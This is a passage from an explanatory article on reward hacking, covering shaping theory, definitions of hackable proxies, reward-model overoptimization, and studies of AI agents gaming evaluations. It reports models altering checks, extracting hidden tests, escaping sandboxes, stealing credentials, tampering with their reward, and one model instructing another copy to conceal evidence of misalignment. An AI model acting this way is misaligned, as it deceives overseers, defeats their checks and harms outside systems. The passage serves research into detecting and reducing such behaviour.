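where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$, the added rewards on any route from the first position to the goal sum to $9-0=9$, however many detours the bicycle takes. Every complete route gains the same amount, so the best route stays the best.

To prove the general case, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest total reward that an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Adding the shaping reward changes this to $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in $s$, the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

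Ng and colleagues assume a finite Markov decision process, a model where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If $\gamma=1$, they also assume that every policy, or rule for choosing actions, eventually reaches an end state with no further rewards. The bicycle example breaks this condition because the bicycle could go back and forth forever, but a small chance that any move ends the ride would fix this. In the abstract of their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues also claim a converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

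Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment whose designers made the same mistake. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Krakovna and colleagues give the same explanation for the boat race, where the reward for hitting targets was not based on a potential.

A potential works much like a starting guess. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given rewards based on a potential makes the same updates as one that doesn't get those rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. In CycleGAN, by contrast, different starting weights can lead to different final translations, because many translations have the same best loss.

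CycleGAN's cycle-consistency and identity losses are also added to a main objective, but they don't have this guarantee. Suppose we treat translating an image as a one-step task, where the state is the input $x$, the action is the choice of output image, and the task then ends. A potential-based reward would be $\gamma\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(x)$, which doesn't depend on the output, so adding it would be safe but wouldn't help in choosing between translations.

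The adversarial loss allows any pairing, so Zhu and colleagues needed terms that change which translation scores best. Any such term can move the optimum towards a wrong translation as well as the right one, as the break-even calculation showed for copying.

### When a designer's reward is open to hacking

A proxy reward is the reward that designers actually use in place of the true reward, which measures what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving the proxy could make the true reward worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals of two rewards under a policy $\pi$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

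$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, the two rewards disagree about which policy is better.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms |
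| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom beat the kitchen alone |

In the first row, it is safe to leave out one room but not two. Ignoring the differences between rooms is safe unless one room is worth more than the other two together.

Even the safe rows become hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose the values are those in the first row, and one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. It earns 0.6 on both rewards. A second policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so it earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The second policy therefore scores lower than the first on the proxy but higher on the true reward.

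Skalse and colleagues prove that if we allow every policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Both rewards use the same frequencies, so outside those two cases, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. However, for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

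The theorem covers finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is also strict, because it does not account for which policies training will reach. For example, a policy that solves climate change would score badly on a proxy for washing dishes, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. They therefore say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

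Only some of CycleGAN's failures fit this definition. In the invented dog-to-cat example, the repainted dog got a better loss than the cat, which is the kind of disagreement that makes a pair of reward functions hackable. A wrong pairing with a perfect loss only ties with the correct one, and Skalse and colleagues don't count ties as hackable. Their definition therefore covers misspecified losses but not underspecified ones. Their theorem also doesn't apply directly, because CycleGAN's adversarial loss isn't a fixed linear reward and changes as the discriminator learns.

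Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparing the trained policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

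The choice of definition affects which CycleGAN failures count as hacking. If the baseline is to leave the image alone, erasing a tumour from a brain scan is hacking because it is worse than the baseline, but returning an image of a dog unchanged is not.

### The cost of leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit part of what a person cares about. In its model, the person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent the attributes from all being high at once. A robot keeps improving an objective that includes only some of them.

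Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 and diversity and well-being start at 6, which makes utility 18.

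As the robot raises the two attributes in its objective, it has to lower the other two. It may pass through the point where all four are 5 and utility is at its maximum of 20. But its objective can still rise, so it continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations, utility rose at first and later fell below its starting level for every choice of two attributes.

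Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, so it would not have settled.

By the second theorem, utility ends up below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't compensate for an endless fall. The precise condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states with at least that utility is closed and bounded. If this condition fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete objective without driving utility permanently below a certain level. The theorem also assumes that utility and the objective are continuous and always increase with their attributes, and that the robot gets as close to the best possible score as the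 world allows.

CycleGAN meets these conditions only in part. Erasing tumours lowered the adversarial loss when the target scans had few of them, so there was a trade-off between the objective and something it omitted. Swapping the labels for trees and buildings frees no resources and doesn't lower the loss, so the theorem doesn't explain that failure. Pixel values also have a fixed range, which limits how large any pixel-based error can be.

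Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by changing the objective at regular intervals as the world changes. Zhu and colleagues did something similar by hand when they added the identity loss after seeing daytime paintings turn into sunsets.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Companies that train language models often can't write a formula for a good answer, so they learn one from people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

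Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. Then they optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold score. One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score followed

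$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy score continues to rise. They fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

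Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early. It kept the model from going as far along the curve but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

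Gao and colleagues mention discriminators alongside reward models as learned objectives that a system can over-optimise, but they mean ones that stay fixed. CycleGAN's discriminators keep learning from the generators' outputs, so a weakness in them may not last. But the formula for the cycle-consistency loss, the term that rewards hidden encoding, stays fixed throughout training.

A more recent study shows how slowly extra data pushes the peak up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat each possible answer as having a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain over the original model is at most

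$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the allowed divergence from the original model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The second part of the bound follows because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. About $2pM$ of those answers are relevant, and the best of that many random draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average.

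With $p=1$, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises this limit by 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. This result suggests letting $K$ grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a larger $K$ risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, while plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula, although the square root did fit better for the larger proxies. The gold standard was again a model rather than people, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

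### Cheating on coding tasks

Tests for programming tasks are also a substitute for what the user wants, although they seem to offer a better objective than a reward model because they can run the code. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a description of a program and a set of visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. An agent that built the described program should pass both. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and smaller models had larger gaps. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

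Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or altering the function that evaluates the work. The rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Simple changes that closed loopholes cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points without reducing task success. This was a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

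Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when they can find an honest solution. The break-even calculation for CycleGAN shows a similar pattern, even though CycleGAN has no such training. Copying gives a lower loss when the generators can't translate accurately enough.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how they treat cheating.

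| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, though METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

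Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success overstates that ability. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review the post, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

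### What models learn from hackable training tasks

Training that rewards cheating on some tasks may also affect how a model behaves on others. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 environments they knew were hackable, taken from Anthropic's real training. They see the result as a plausible picture of what could happen without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking.

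The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and then did worse things in simulated tests. In a cybersecurity test, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building biological weapons. In one simulation, it attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, even though it had found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset there but had stopped for ethical reasons.

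The model behaved well in tests that had no clear grader and no harmful way to earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no signs of self-preservation, research sabotage or reward-seeking beyond the current task, and they describe the model as seeking reward within each task. Ordinary tests of its behaviour revealed little, which made the problem hard to find.

Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. That makes the hackable tasks a plausible cause, but the earlier version had also had less reinforcement learning overall. A model with the same amount of training on tasks without loopholes would be a better comparison. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for recent incidents where AI agents attacked real systems.

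In its 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment of that severity. It has since added tests that target such behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted systems.

### Training that reduces reward hacking

The most direct remedy is to remove the loopholes before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a Xiaomi model, explains how coding tasks can leak their answers, for example through files left behind when the project is built with the correct solution. The developers cleaned up the tasks, then used a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining exploits. It found many. They fixed these and repeated the process until the agent found no working exploit in any environment.

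An agent's failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites a post from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If the title is correct, the screening missed a great deal. Researchers also tried to close a loophole in CycleGAN by putting filters and noise between its generators, and this too worked only partly.

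Another approach is to accept that some cheating will occur and try to limit what the model learns from it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as changing the training prompts so they explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. One such prompt, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), asks the model to exploit any loophole because this will help the developers test their environments. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when asked, without learning that cheating is acceptable in general.

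*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on arithmetic puzzles where the model could edit the file that checks its answer. Two small Qwen models cheated on nearly 100% of training tasks when the prompt pointed to the loophole. When the experimenters removed that prompt after training, the cheating nearly stopped. But the models could still cheat, so an ordinary request that resembled the training prompt might bring the behaviour back.

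Other ways of changing a model's outlook have worked less well. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that training on artificial documents didn't protect a model against the wider misbehaviour that can follow from reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that character training, which aims to give a model stable values, did not prevent reward hacking. The experimenters gave gpt-oss-20b this training before exposing it to hackable coding tasks. They then used programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests.

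*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes labelling each training task with the kind of evaluation it will receive, so that the model can learn how weak feedback relates to what the designers want. The paper presents two deliberately small experiments as initial evidence only.

For now, Qi and colleagues recommend searching environments for exploits, monitoring training, and using methods such as inoculation prompting for the cheating that still occurs. They expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models become more capable.

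### How far the comparison with CycleGAN goes

Both CycleGAN and these agents learned to score well on the literal objective in ways their designers hadn't foreseen. CycleGAN lowered its measured error by hiding the dots on the roof in the map, and an agent lowered its error by memorising test inputs in a table instead of producing a working compiler.

A CycleGAN generator only turns one image into another. It receives no description of its loss and no information about whether it is still in training. It also can't take actions such as editing the code that computes the loss, so it can't engage in reward tampering (interfering with the objective itself). Its outputs do influence the objective, because the discriminator trains on them, but that training teaches the discriminator to detect them. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, could extract the files that described the right answer, and Hacker-Opus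 continued an attack after describing its target as real.

A system that produces a misleading output is deliberately deceiving an observer only if it has some representation of what the observer believes and acts in order to make or keep that belief false. An experimenter could look for this in a language model by telling it in some trials that a person will read its work and in others that nobody will, then comparing what it does. CycleGAN has no equivalent test, because the trained generator produces the same map from the same photograph whoever is looking.

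Evidence about deception in language models has to come from language models. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that these problems were visible enough for OpenAI to catch, and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of them, since those models might have learned to evade monitoring.

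CycleGAN's hidden encoding involved no intention to hide anything, so a hidden pattern in a language model's text is not enough to show deception. An investigator would need further evidence, such as the pattern appearing only when the model has been told that someone is monitoring it.
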